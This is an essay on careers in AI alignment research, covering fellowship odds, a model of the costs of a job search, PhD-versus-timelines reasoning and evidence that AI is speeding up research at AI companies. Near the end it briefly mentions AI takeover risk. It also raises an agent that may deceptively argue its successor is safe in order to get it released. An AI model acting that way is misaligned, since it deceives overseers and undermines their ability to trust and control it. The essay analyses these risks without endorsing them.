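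Fear makes this worse for some people. One commenter described believing that the world will end unless you help and that you aren't good enough to help, so every day off feels like a betrayal. Another worried more about people who do the work out of vague obligation than about those who are excited by it, even if they aren't good at it yet. The writer in Southeast Asia admitted that they would rather not work on alignment, but expected to feel guilty for the rest of their life if they didn't. Someone in that position could try the research for a month, as one commenter suggested, and stop if it feels bad.

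### Which obstacles money can remove

Money can pay for living costs, travel and the hours that applicants spend on work tests. The urban planner earned $1,510 for 27 hours of tests. For many people, a longer grant would help more than a larger one. Two years at Möhn's rate would cost $120,000, well within BlueDot's limit, and would give a funder time to see whether the person was any good. The $50 million that went to Kairos could pay for about 400 such grants, but there aren't nearly enough mentors for 400 more beginners.

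A grant can also pay for an immigration lawyer, a degree abroad or childcare, but it can't guarantee a visa or replace a partner's career in another city. Employers could remove some of the other obstacles fairly easily by hiring faster and telling candidates why they were rejected.

Money helps much less when someone doesn't enjoy research. Möhn liked writing software because he could tell when it worked, whereas in research he always wondered whether he was doing anything useful. Even with a good mentor and another two years of funding, he might still have gone back to software.

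## The odds of getting a post and the cost of a failed attempt

Someone who gives up a salary to look for alignment work may search for months and find nothing. To judge whether the risk is sensible, she needs to know how often people like her succeed, what she would lose by failing, and how much she would add by taking a job that other good candidates also wanted. Evidence on success rates is the easiest to find, because fellowships report some of their numbers.

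### How many applicants get in

Many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, puts its own rate at around 3% and the range for similar programmes at 1–5%. MATS took a slightly larger share in summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, gives these totals:

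| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' own selection | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants' chances varied widely around the average. About a quarter of those who got to a work test or interview received an offer, but most applicants never reached a mentor.

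The number of applicants is also a weaker measure of competition than it seems. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, a forum user who briefly ran an AI start-up reports getting more than 300 applicants for each job without advertising any of them. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for, and those few tend to get several offers. If so, strong candidates have much better odds than the acceptance rate suggests, and other candidates have worse odds.

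Applying takes time even for people who keep their jobs. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer. The general form took 4 hours, applications to particular mentors 13, a coding test 2 and a work test 3. If all 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 spent 4 hours on the general form, together they spent about 70 hours on it for every offer MATS made. Pivotal has shortened its main form so that most people can finish it in under an hour, and applying to each mentor takes another 15 to 30 minutes.

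### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. Fellows in other programs are unlikely to have similar odds. Research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. If 80% of them stayed, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to a field that had about 1,100 in 2025. Some people do two fellowships, so the number of newcomers would be smaller, but to absorb them the field would still have to grow far faster than the 25% a year that Ryan Kidd of MATS estimates.

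MATS alumni also had several advantages. The programme is the best known of its kind, and mentors had picked them out of a large pool, so some would have found jobs without it. Most of them graduated when fewer fellows were competing for jobs. Its alumni also seem to benefit from having been chosen. When a 2025 survey asked what MATS had done for them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference, according to MATS. A short remote programme could teach the same skills and still do much less for a person's résumé. (Only 123 alumni answered, and the successful ones were probably keener to.)

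*Where do AI safety fellows go?* offers only limited evidence that the 80% figure holds elsewhere. It covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including some in policy and journalism, and finds that around 80% work in AI safety. But the sample came from LinkedIn, where perhaps a third to a half of alumni list their fellowship. For example, it includes 218 people from MATS, which claimed 446 alumni at the time. A commenter pointed out that people who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship. If everyone missing from the sample had left, the real figure would be only 27–40%. It is almost certainly higher, but we can't tell from this sample by how much. The analyst also judged quickly, with help from AI tools, who counted as working in AI safety, and describes the result as directional.

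About 11% of the people in the sample later did another fellowship, so "still in the field" can mean a second temporary position as well as a permanent job. Another commenter wondered how many of them mainly needed the money and would have been better off with a grant.

These figures leave out the people whom fellowships rejected. If all 126 people with offers from MATS accepted and 80% stayed in the field, that would be 101 people, or 4.6% of applicants. Nobody has published what happened to the other 95%.

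Some rejected applicants apply again, and they have better odds than first-timers. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Part of the gap is probably because people who came close are more likely to try again, but it is still a reason not to treat one rejection as final.

### Alice's six months

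In 2025 Dan MacKinlay published a model of this gamble. His example is Alice, a fictional software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. She wants to know how good her chances must be for the search to be worthwhile.

A candidate makes λ applications a year, each with a chance p of success. A job would leave her better off by Δ a year, counting her pay, her donations and the good her work does, all in dollars. Dividing Δ by a discount rate ρ converts this yearly gain into a lump sum. Searching costs her c a year in lost income and savings.

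The expected gain from a year of searching is therefore λpΔ/ρ. The search is worthwhile if this gain is more than c, so the break-even chance of success per application is p* = cρ/(λΔ).

In MacKinlay's example Alice donates $18,000 a year, a failed six-month search costs her $25,000, and the new job would cost her $78,000 a year in pay and donations. The other inputs here are illustrative, chosen to be consistent with the results he reports:

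| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Applications a year (λ) | 24 (illustrative) |
| Cost of searching for a year (c) | $50,000 |
| Discount rate (ρ) | One-third, which makes a yearly gain worth three times its size (illustrative) |
| Value of a year of her work in the new job | $100,000 (illustrative) |
| Pay and donations lost each year | $78,000 |
| Yearly gain (Δ) | $22,000 |

With these figures, Alice breaks even if each application has about a 3.2% chance of success. Two applications a month would then give her a 6.3% chance of a gain worth $66,000. That is an expected gain of about $4,200, which is also what a month of searching costs. Over the full six months she would have a 32% chance of getting a job, so the search can be reasonable even though it will probably fail.

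The length of her runway, ℓ, doesn't affect the break-even chance, but it does affect how much she stands to gain or lose. The expected value of the whole attempt is

(λpΔ/ρ − c) × (1 − e^(−(ρ + λp)ℓ)) / (ρ + λp).

The first part is the expected gain from each year of searching, minus that year's cost. The second is her expected search time, discounted and allowing for the chance that she finds a job early. With these inputs, the attempt is worth about $10,000 if each application has a 5% chance of success, and is a loss of about $15,000 if the chance is 1%.

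The break-even chance depends heavily on what her work would be worth. Earlier estimates of the value of research differ so much that they can justify almost any decision:

| Value of a year of her work | Break-even chance per application | Chance of a job within six months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $78,000 or less | None is high enough | |
| $100,000 | 3.2% | 32% |
| $200,000 | 0.57% | 6.6% |
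| $620,000, from the informal grantmaking survey | 0.13% | 1.5% |
| $5.1 million, from Hazem | 0.014% | 0.17% |

Alice should try even with only a 1 in 600 chance of finding a job in six months if Hazem's figure is right, but if MacKinlay's much lower valuation is right, she should be fairly confident of finding one before she resigns.

*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes at least one real search to compare with the model, that of an urban planner who became operations director at MATS. He sent 24 applications in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025, and got one job. That is about 2% per application, or 0.75 offers a year, almost the same as the 0.76 at which Alice breaks even. But people who search as long and find nothing are less likely to write about it, so the typical rate is probably lower. The planner was also looking for operations work, so the rate for technical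 jobs may be different.

### What a run of rejections means

The model treats the outcome of each application as independent of the others, which MacKinlay warns is too optimistic. If one employer thinks Alice knows too little machine learning, the next will probably think so too.

Suppose there are two kinds of applicant who look the same on paper. One gets a fifth of the jobs she applies for, and the other gets none. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that she is the first kind, so her average chance per application is 4%, which is above the break-even level. If her applications were independent, 12 of them would give her a 39% chance of a job. But they all depend on which kind of applicant she is, so her chance is only 19%.

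Rejections should therefore lower her estimate of her chances. After two of them, the chance that she is the stronger kind falls from 20% to 14%, and her chance on the next application falls to 2.8%. That is below the break-even level, so on these numbers she should go back to her old job after about a month. But employers rarely answer that quickly, so she could use up her savings before she learned anything.

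### When the runner-up is nearly as good

So far Alice has counted everything she would do in the job as her impact, but her counterfactual impact is only how much more she would do than the next candidate. MacKinlay shows that this difference depends on how unevenly ability is spread among the applicants.

If ability is thin-tailed, the best people are better than average but not enormously so. If it is heavy-tailed, a few people are many times better than everyone else. Suppose a single job is open, the average applicant would be worth 100 units a year in it, and the employer always hires the best one. The table compares a thin-tailed distribution (the exponential) with a heavy-tailed one (the Fréchet distribution with shape 2):

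| Applicants | Thin tail: best applicant | Thin tail: lead over runner-up | Heavy tail: best applicant | Heavy tail: lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 141 | 83 |
| 10 | 293 | 100 | 316 | 162 |
| 100 | 519 | 100 | 1,000 | 501 |
| 1,000 | 749 | 100 | 3,162 | 1,581 |

In the thin-tailed case, a larger applicant pool improves the runner-up as much as the winner, so the winner adds 100 units on average however many people apply. Employers usually hire someone better than the average applicant, so if a hire is worth $100,000 a year, the average applicant is worth less. If that average is below $78,000, Alice loses more by moving than she can expect to add, even if she gets the job.

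In the heavy-tailed case, beating more applicants is better evidence that she is exceptional, and the runner-up is further behind. Her chance of getting the post falls as more people apply, but she would add more if she got it, almost ten times as much with 1,000 applicants as with 10. That could justify a large pay cut and a low chance of success.

Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. 80,000 Hours thinks talent is often heavy-tailed and that the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often significant. The ratings MATS mentors give their fellows can't settle the question. They average a little over 7 out of 10, so a fellow who was ten times as useful as the rest couldn't get a score that showed it.

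### Whether too many people apply

When more people apply, the field can choose better candidates, but it also loses something with each failed attempt, such as the donations Alice would have made during those six months. MacKinlay weighs these gains and losses to find the number of applicants that is best for the field. In one heavy-tailed example, that number is about 11,600, but people keep applying until there are more than 178,000. He concludes that the field could attract far too many applicants, even if they all understand that they may displace someone.

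He explains that trying costs each person little. Alice's search costs about $2,000 per application, which at a discount rate of one-third is like giving up $690 a year. The field loses her donations of $18,000 a year.

This result seems to rely on giving Alice too many chances. If 2,400 people apply for 24 jobs in a year, the average applicant has a 1% chance of getting one. MacKinlay's model uses that 1% as Alice's chance on each application, and she makes 24 of them, so her chance over the year would be 21%. If all 2,400 applicants had a 21% chance, they would fill more than 500 jobs, but there are only 24.

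Without those extra chances, the conclusion reverses. A failed attempt costs Alice $25,000, but it costs the field only the $9,000 she would have donated. Her pay cut is also a loss to her but not to the field. If she judges her counterfactual impact correctly, she will give up sooner than is best for the field. Too many people could still apply if they overestimate their chances or forget about the runner-up, but better information would help correct those mistakes. So the gap between 11,600 and 178,000 is a poor reason for a good candidate to stay away.

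### How well employers choose

MATS data suggest that employers often can't recognise the best applicant, although the table of runners-up assumes they always do. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what the programme knew about fellows before they arrived with how their mentors later rated them. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them (MATS, 2026).

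Selection may work better than this suggests, because only people who got in have ratings. A coding test could be very good at screening out people who can't program and still not predict ratings among those who passed. The ratings are also imprecise, because they mostly reflect one overall impression and a fellow's results depend partly on the project and the mentor. Most likely, MATS can tell who is clearly unready but has to guess when it ranks people near the cut-off.

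How much a successful applicant adds depends partly on how well employers can judge applicants. If an employer picked at random from the 1,000 applicants whose value is heavy-tailed, it would get someone worth 100 units on average instead of 3,162, and a larger pool would not raise that average. Someone who narrowly wins a place also probably displaces a person who is about as good, and so adds little by taking it. In summer 2026, for example, MATS put 63 applicants on its waiting list, each of whom had been ranked by at least one mentor or group.

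80,000 Hours says organisations may struggle to fill senior posts at all. If so, an experienced researcher who takes one displaces nobody, and all the work she does there is additional. Displacement should therefore worry a beginner applying for a popular fellowship more than an experienced engineer or manager.

Programmes look for different things, so a runner-up at one may suit another better. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes that rejection letters direct people to other programmes and suggest ways to improve. If the runner-up finds an equally good place, the winner adds a full year of work, minus whatever the last person displaced would have done.

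### Creating a post

Alice could also avoid the competition by starting an organisation, which could create jobs for the people she would otherwise have competed with. MATS says 10% of its alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups, and it added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 fellowship.

Alice could instead spend the same $25,000 and six months trying to raise money for an organisation of five people. If each of them did $100,000 more good a year than they otherwise would, the organisation would add $500,000 a year. Subtracting the $78,000 that Alice loses leaves a net gain of $422,000 a year, worth about $1.27 million at the same discount rate. To break even, she needs only a 2% chance of getting it funded, compared with a 32% chance of getting a job.

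That comparison depends mostly on what the five people would have done otherwise. If they would have found equally good jobs elsewhere, the organisation adds nothing and Alice has lost money. A grant to her may also mean one fewer grant for somebody else. Founding an organisation makes most sense when existing ones have no room for good candidates, and some of the people on the waiting lists may be in that position. But they would need supervision, and mentors are still scarce.

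### Donating the cost of the attempt

If Alice can afford to lose $25,000 on a search, she can afford to stay in her job and donate the $25,000 instead. MacKinlay thinks people with costs like hers should usually do this, unless they have strong evidence that a few people are far more able than the rest and that they are among those few.

In the model, a dollar Alice keeps is worth the same as a dollar she gives away, so searching and donating are equally good at the break-even chance. Below that chance she should donate, and above it she should search if she is willing to take the risk. The average BlueDot transition grant is about $63,000, so two or three people in her position could together fund an attempt by someone with better odds.

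Donating is also risky, because grants can fail. The argument for donating also depends on the assumption that a year of her work is worth about $100,000. If the true figure is $620,000, she does better by searching if she has more than about a 1.5% chance of getting a job in six months, which many experienced engineers could reasonably expect.

One reader of MacKinlay's post said they donate only to animal welfare but might be better suited to working on AI safety. Switching to AI safety would mean giving up those donations, and the reader would first have to decide how much each cause matters.

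### Finding out before resigning

MacKinlay advises applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one. This changes the calculation more than anything else Alice can easily control. She earns about $180,000 a year, or roughly $90 an hour, so a two-hour application costs her about $180 of her time. For a gain worth $66,000, applying is worthwhile if she has at least a 0.3% chance of success, about a tenth of the chance she needs if she resigns first. The field also loses almost nothing, because she keeps donating.

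Long applications remove most of this advantage. If she spent 22 hours on each one, as yeedrag did, each would cost her about $2,000, roughly what an application would cost her if she resigned. She should therefore start with short forms and spend longer only when an employer shows interest. She shouldn't apply for everything, though, because reviewers at fellowships with thousands of applicants have little time to read each application properly.

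Applying tests whether employers want her, but it doesn't tell her much about whether she would enjoy the work or be good at it. She could find out by joining a programme such as SPAR, which is remote and accepts people part-time. In late 2025 it accepted about 300 people at a time, roughly three times as many as MATS. It doesn't pay a stipend, but she would keep her salary.

A transition grant can help Alice decide as well as pay her rent. MacKinlay suggests that people in her position shouldn't quit if a major funder turns them down. This is sensible for someone close to the break-even point, but funders make mistakes, and she could reasonably give more weight to the opinion of a researcher who has worked with her. If she gets a grant, the search costs her much less, but the money could have gone to somebody else, so the grant may still be a poor use of the field's money even if it benefits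 her.

MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people they interview and hire for each kind of job, and how many apply, and to tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked. Even one extra line in a rejection letter would be useful, because an engineer who just missed a place has a good reason to apply again, and one who failed the first screen should probably keep her job while she works out why. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggests that organisations recruit together and share a list of candidates who have passed their tests, so that people don't have to prove the same thing to every employer.

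## How much time is left for human research

Two people can agree about the risk from AI, their own ability and what a PhD would teach them, and still disagree about whether to train first. They might disagree because one expects people to be doing useful alignment research in 2045, while the other expects AI to do nearly all of it by 2029. Training first means giving up productive years now for better ones later, and if the second person is right, there will be little time to use the training.

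People in the field use "timelines" to mean estimates of how long it will be before AI can do most intellectual work, including research. Timelines matter most to people considering long training. A five-year PhD that starts in autumn 2027 ends in 2032, while a two-year engineering job that starts today ends in late 2028.

### Whether a PhD takes too long

Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that people give timelines too much weight when deciding whether to do a PhD. He thought applicants would learn more by asking how well a particular PhD suited them: how much direction the supervisor gives, how closely the group works together, and whether the job they want afterwards requires the degree.

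His main point was that an event may well happen years after its median forecast date, which people overlook when they dismiss a six-year PhD as absurd. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then gave July 2027 as their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They also gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years from when he was writing, and a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's definition. Leaving out that 9%, a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, even if all work after AGI is worthless. So a PhD that slightly more than doubled a person's impact would be worth the wait.

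Lawsen didn't trust these forecasts much. He thought the true uncertainty was wider, which makes planning around one date even less sensible. But he noted that wider uncertainty might also make very early dates more likely.

He also argued that a PhD is closer to an entry-level research job than to six years of doing nothing, citing Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD. Someone who skips the degree will spend a year or two learning the basics anyway. But he thought it seemed a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether you could go straight into the job. He also warned that the most advanced models are harder to study at universities. This matters more if AGI is close, because AGI would then probably come from today's methods.

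One commenter agreed with nearly all of this but not with the title. They argued that if AGI is likely to come sooner than people used to think, fewer people should do PhDs, and that an adviser who says timelines hardly matter is assuming particular timelines. Another commenter thought Lawsen had left out the main reason for urgency, which is that early work is worth more. The field was growing by 40% or more a year and would probably still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, so a year of work now might be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year a decade later. Many projects also need the results of earlier ones, so a hundred people working for one year can't do what ten people can do in ten years.

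Lawsen agreed that this mattered but listed several opposing considerations. People who work just before AGI will know much more about what it looks like. Research leads may become more valuable as a field gains more junior researchers who need direction. Work after AGI probably has some value. The commenter conceded that some work could become more valuable later.

*"Endgame safety" for AGI* rejects the argument that resources should move away from present research because later researchers will understand AGI better. The argument is weak partly because some research has to be done in sequence, so better knowledge in the final year can't replace groundwork that takes five years.

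### When a delay pays

A simple model illustrates when each side is right, though its inputs are guesses. Suppose human alignment work has a constant risk, at a rate of h a year, of becoming moot because AI does it better or a catastrophe has ended it, and that the value of each unit of work falls at a rate of d a year as the field grows. Work done t years from now is then worth, on average, e^(−(h+d)t) times as much as the same work done today.

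Over an open-ended career, starting now is worth 1/(h+d). If someone instead trains for T years, produces nothing in that time, and then produces m times as much, her career is worth m × e^(−(h+d)T)/(h+d). The delay is worthwhile only if m is greater than e^((h+d)T).

A PhD student who does some useful research has a lower bar to clear. If she does a share r of what she would have done outside, the bar is r + (1 − r) × e^((h+d)T). For a five-year PhD:

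| Rate at which human work becomes moot (h) | Median time left | Bar with no useful research during the PhD | Bar with half as much as outside | Bar with no useful research and d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 14 years | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 40% a year | 1.7 years | 7.4 | 4.2 | 12.2 |

When d is zero and the student produces nothing, the bar is 2^(PhD length / median time left). Shortening the median from 25 years to 20 raises the bar only from 1.15 to 1.19, but shortening it from seven years to three raises the bar from 1.6 to 3.2. Lawsen's claim therefore holds for people with long timelines but not for people with short ones. The second commenter similarly said that a shift from 25 years to 20 wouldn't matter, but that the chance of AGI within ten years could matter a lot.

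The growth of the field may matter as much as AGI does. If each doubling of the field is equally useful, a unit of work loses value as fast as the field grows. Ryan Kidd estimates that the field grows 25% a year. At that rate, five unproductive years would have to triple a person's later output to be worthwhile, even if AI never learned to do research. This calculation seems to undervalue PhDs, for the reasons Lawsen gave, but it means that even a person with long timelines can't ignore the value lost by waiting.

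The model is also biased against PhDs because it assumes that someone who starts now is fully productive from the first day. Hazem estimates that she would begin at 0.3 of an average researcher's output and reach 0.8 in her fifth year, so a PhD would mostly replace her junior years. Accounting for this lowers the bar from 2.7 to 2.1 when h is 20% and d is zero, measured relative to what she would be producing by then without the PhD.

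Nobody has measured how much a PhD multiplies anyone's output. A PhD could easily double the output of someone who would otherwise never learn to lead research. For a good engineer who wants to run other people's experiments, even a multiplier of 1.3 might be optimistic.

### Three futures and which to plan for

Benjamin Todd described three scenarios in his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In the first, staff at the AI companies are right that AI will be able to do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, they are somewhat too optimistic, and bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, today's methods stop working well, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

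People who favour planning for short timelines say this scenario is the most dangerous, because the world would be least prepared and few people would have had time to help. They also argue that someone who plans for short timelines and turns out to be wrong can usually change plans later. The second commenter on Lawsen's post suggests that a person who thinks short, medium and long timelines are equally likely might act as if their chances were 70%, 15% and 15%.

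Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the inference that people have more influence in more dangerous scenarios. It separates how likely each scenario is from how much a given strategy would achieve in it. A scenario can be very dangerous and still offer a newcomer little to do. Forethought calls its note rough and isn't very confident in its conclusions. The distinction is still useful, especially for a student who would be taking classes when the first scenario ended.

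*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a 2023 forum post, proposes an exercise for newcomers. They write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date. They estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk, multiply that by the probability they gave its date, and work towards the plan with the highest score. The post was a response to people who had come to expect AGI soon and dropped their other plans for quick projects, though many lacked the experience to achieve much quickly.

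This exercise can go wrong if people score each plan only in the future it was made for. The table uses Todd's scenarios and invented numbers for one person, with the scenarios' chances in brackets:

| Plan | Achieves in scenario 1 (40%) | Scenario 2 (35%) | Scenario 3 (25%) | Score in its own scenario | Score across all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start research now | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.78 |
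| Engineering job for two years, then research | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 1.66 |
| Five-year PhD, then research | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

The PhD ranks first if each plan is judged only in the scenario it assumes, but last if each is judged across all three. The "~" in the post's title means "roughly", and the post suggests blending plans, mainly for people who dislike risk. But on these numbers, even someone who doesn't mind risk should check how each plan does when its forecast is wrong.

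Commenters found other weak points. One had often heard aspiring researchers say they might as well do a PhD because they would have no impact if timelines were short. The commenter thought they underrated what they could do quickly, especially outside research. Another had seen people make useful contributions within a year, though mostly people who already knew machine learning. A third pointed out that a plan should also produce evidence. Someone who spends five years on coursework learns little about whether she is good at alignment research, so revising the plan every year won't help her much.

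Todd's view falls between the two positions. He thinks most people should plan for a future slightly longer than the shortest one, because training still makes many of them much more able to help. In his view, established professionals can focus on the shortest scenario, while younger people should usually aim for the slightly longer one. He doesn't think anyone should assume that they can help only within the next three years.

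His advice supports doing a PhD less than it seems to. A student who starts in autumn 2027 finishes in 2032, which in the second scenario is about when AI becomes able to do the research. She would have to do most of her useful work as a student, or leave early. Lawsen pointed out that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which makes enrolling less risky. But he also noted that people will have time to change their plans if AGI turns out to be far off, but not if it arrives early. That is a reason to act as if time were somewhat shorter than one's best guess.

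### How much research AI already does

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.) Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

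The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, as Lorica also reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like. But METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

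The most important finding for career timing is that, from what METR heard, AI mostly assists researchers and does little on its own, though there were signs that this would change soon. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, but progress had only doubled. They may have overestimated, since the figure comes partly from informal polls. Or they may be 12 times as fast at some tasks while other things, such as computing power or decisions about what to try next, limit the whole project.

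OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents were still weak at planning experiments and at research judgement, and work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

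Ideas at OpenAI still came mainly from people. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their central ideas. One interviewee had no confidence that this human advantage would last much longer.

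It is getting harder to tell how much time is left for human research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

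### Why the forecasts are so far apart

According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Five months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had published forecasts with much later dates from a panel of experts and superforecasters. Assuming the milestone they were forecasting comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

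A person could accept both forecasts, because they are about different things. Christiano was talking about the danger of losing control. The panel estimated when AI will beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single profession could delay that date by years. AI might learn to do alignment research, or to take over, long before it outperforms the best diplomats.

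Neither gives the date an applicant needs, when another human researcher stops being useful. Jack Clark of Anthropic comes closer, with an estimated 60% chance that AI automates AI research by the end of 2028, which Todd cited in May. If human alignment work stopped being useful at the same moment, h would be about 35% a year, and a five-year PhD with no useful research would have to multiply later output by nearly 6. If it stopped being useful only in 2050, the PhD would have to multiply later output by about 1.2. Clark's date is probably too early, because companies could automate much of the work on capabilities before they can trust AI to judge alignment. The panel's date is probably too late, and the panel also answered in April and May, before METR's findings, which surprised close observers. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt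 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

If someone's median estimate for when human research stops mattering is around 2031, the chance of that happening in any given year (h) is about 15%. For a five-year PhD to lead to as much useful research as skipping it, the PhD has to roughly double her later output if she does no useful research as a student, or multiply it by about 1.6 if she does half as much as she would have outside.

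### Brief openings in policy

Useful policy work is spread unevenly over the years, so the delay model, which is based on an even spread, describes it poorly. An official may ignore a proposal for two years and then want a draft by Friday because of an incident or a new bill. A few such weeks could account for most of what a person in AI policy achieves, and nobody can predict when they will come.

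Some of the people who made a difference when COVID-19 spread in March 2020 had spent years writing pandemic plans. Others had no special preparation but were in the right place and acted quickly. This suggests preparing proposals now and staying close enough to decision-makers to hear when a proposal is suddenly useful. A job that leaves no time for anything else makes this hard, and so does a six-year degree unless the student can pause it at short notice.

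Technical researchers have less reason to plan this way, since most of their projects need months of steady work. But if a company finds a particular kind of deception, an engineer who already knows how to test for it will be much more useful in the following week than one who first has to read about it.

### Whether new researchers will still matter

People draw opposite conclusions from the evidence on automation. Pessimists conclude that a newcomer is training for a job that is about to disappear. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of a beginner's work consists of such directed tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March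 2028 and thinks such a system could also work on alignment. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A mentor with a few spare hours a week might reasonably spend them on agents instead of a fellow.

The optimistic conclusion is that when AI does most of a job, the remaining part becomes more valuable. Todd gives the example of radiologists. AI has been good at reading scans for years, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that. Their numbers have grown, and in the US they still earn about $500,000 a year on average. He sees the same pattern among software engineers, who now spend their days reviewing agents' code and say they are busier than before.

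Suppose an alignment project takes ten days, two of them spent deciding what to test and whether to believe the result (the numbers are invented). If agents do the other eight days' work almost instantly, a person who makes those decisions well can finish five times as many projects, but a person who can do only the work the agents now do adds nothing.

So both conclusions can be right, about different people. OpenAI's staffing offers some support for the optimistic one. TechRadar reports that recorded contributions to safety and alignment work there grew 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of the company's research categories, and that OpenAI attributed this to hiring and to existing staff changing jobs. A company with some of the world's best agents was still adding people to this work. That might not continue, and it is better evidence about experienced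 staff than about beginners.

Alignment may also need human judgement for longer than other AI research does. Much alignment work has no clear right answer, while METR's findings are mostly about tasks that do. Asking AI to check whether AI is trustworthy adds a further difficulty. A computer can often verify an agent's proof, but if the agent argues that its successor is safe, somebody has to decide whether to believe it, and the agent may be wrong or may be trying to get the successor released. Work on how to make that decision well would be useful before and during the handover.

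But Todd expects the value of the human part to rise only until automation is nearly complete, after which it could fall very quickly, so it matters how fast newcomers learn. Researchers have usually developed judgement by running experiments for years and finding out which hunches were wrong, but agents now run many of those experiments. A newcomer who lets agents do everything may never learn to spot a bad result, but one who predicts each result, checks the agent's work and asks an experienced researcher what she missed could get through far more experiments in a year than a student could in 2023.

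If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, there might be little time left. Someone who starts a fellowship in early 2027 would have about a year before then, and a PhD student who starts that autumn would have about six months. But OpenAI is aiming for a researcher that works under human supervision, so even if the company meets its target, it will need people who can tell good alignment research from bad.
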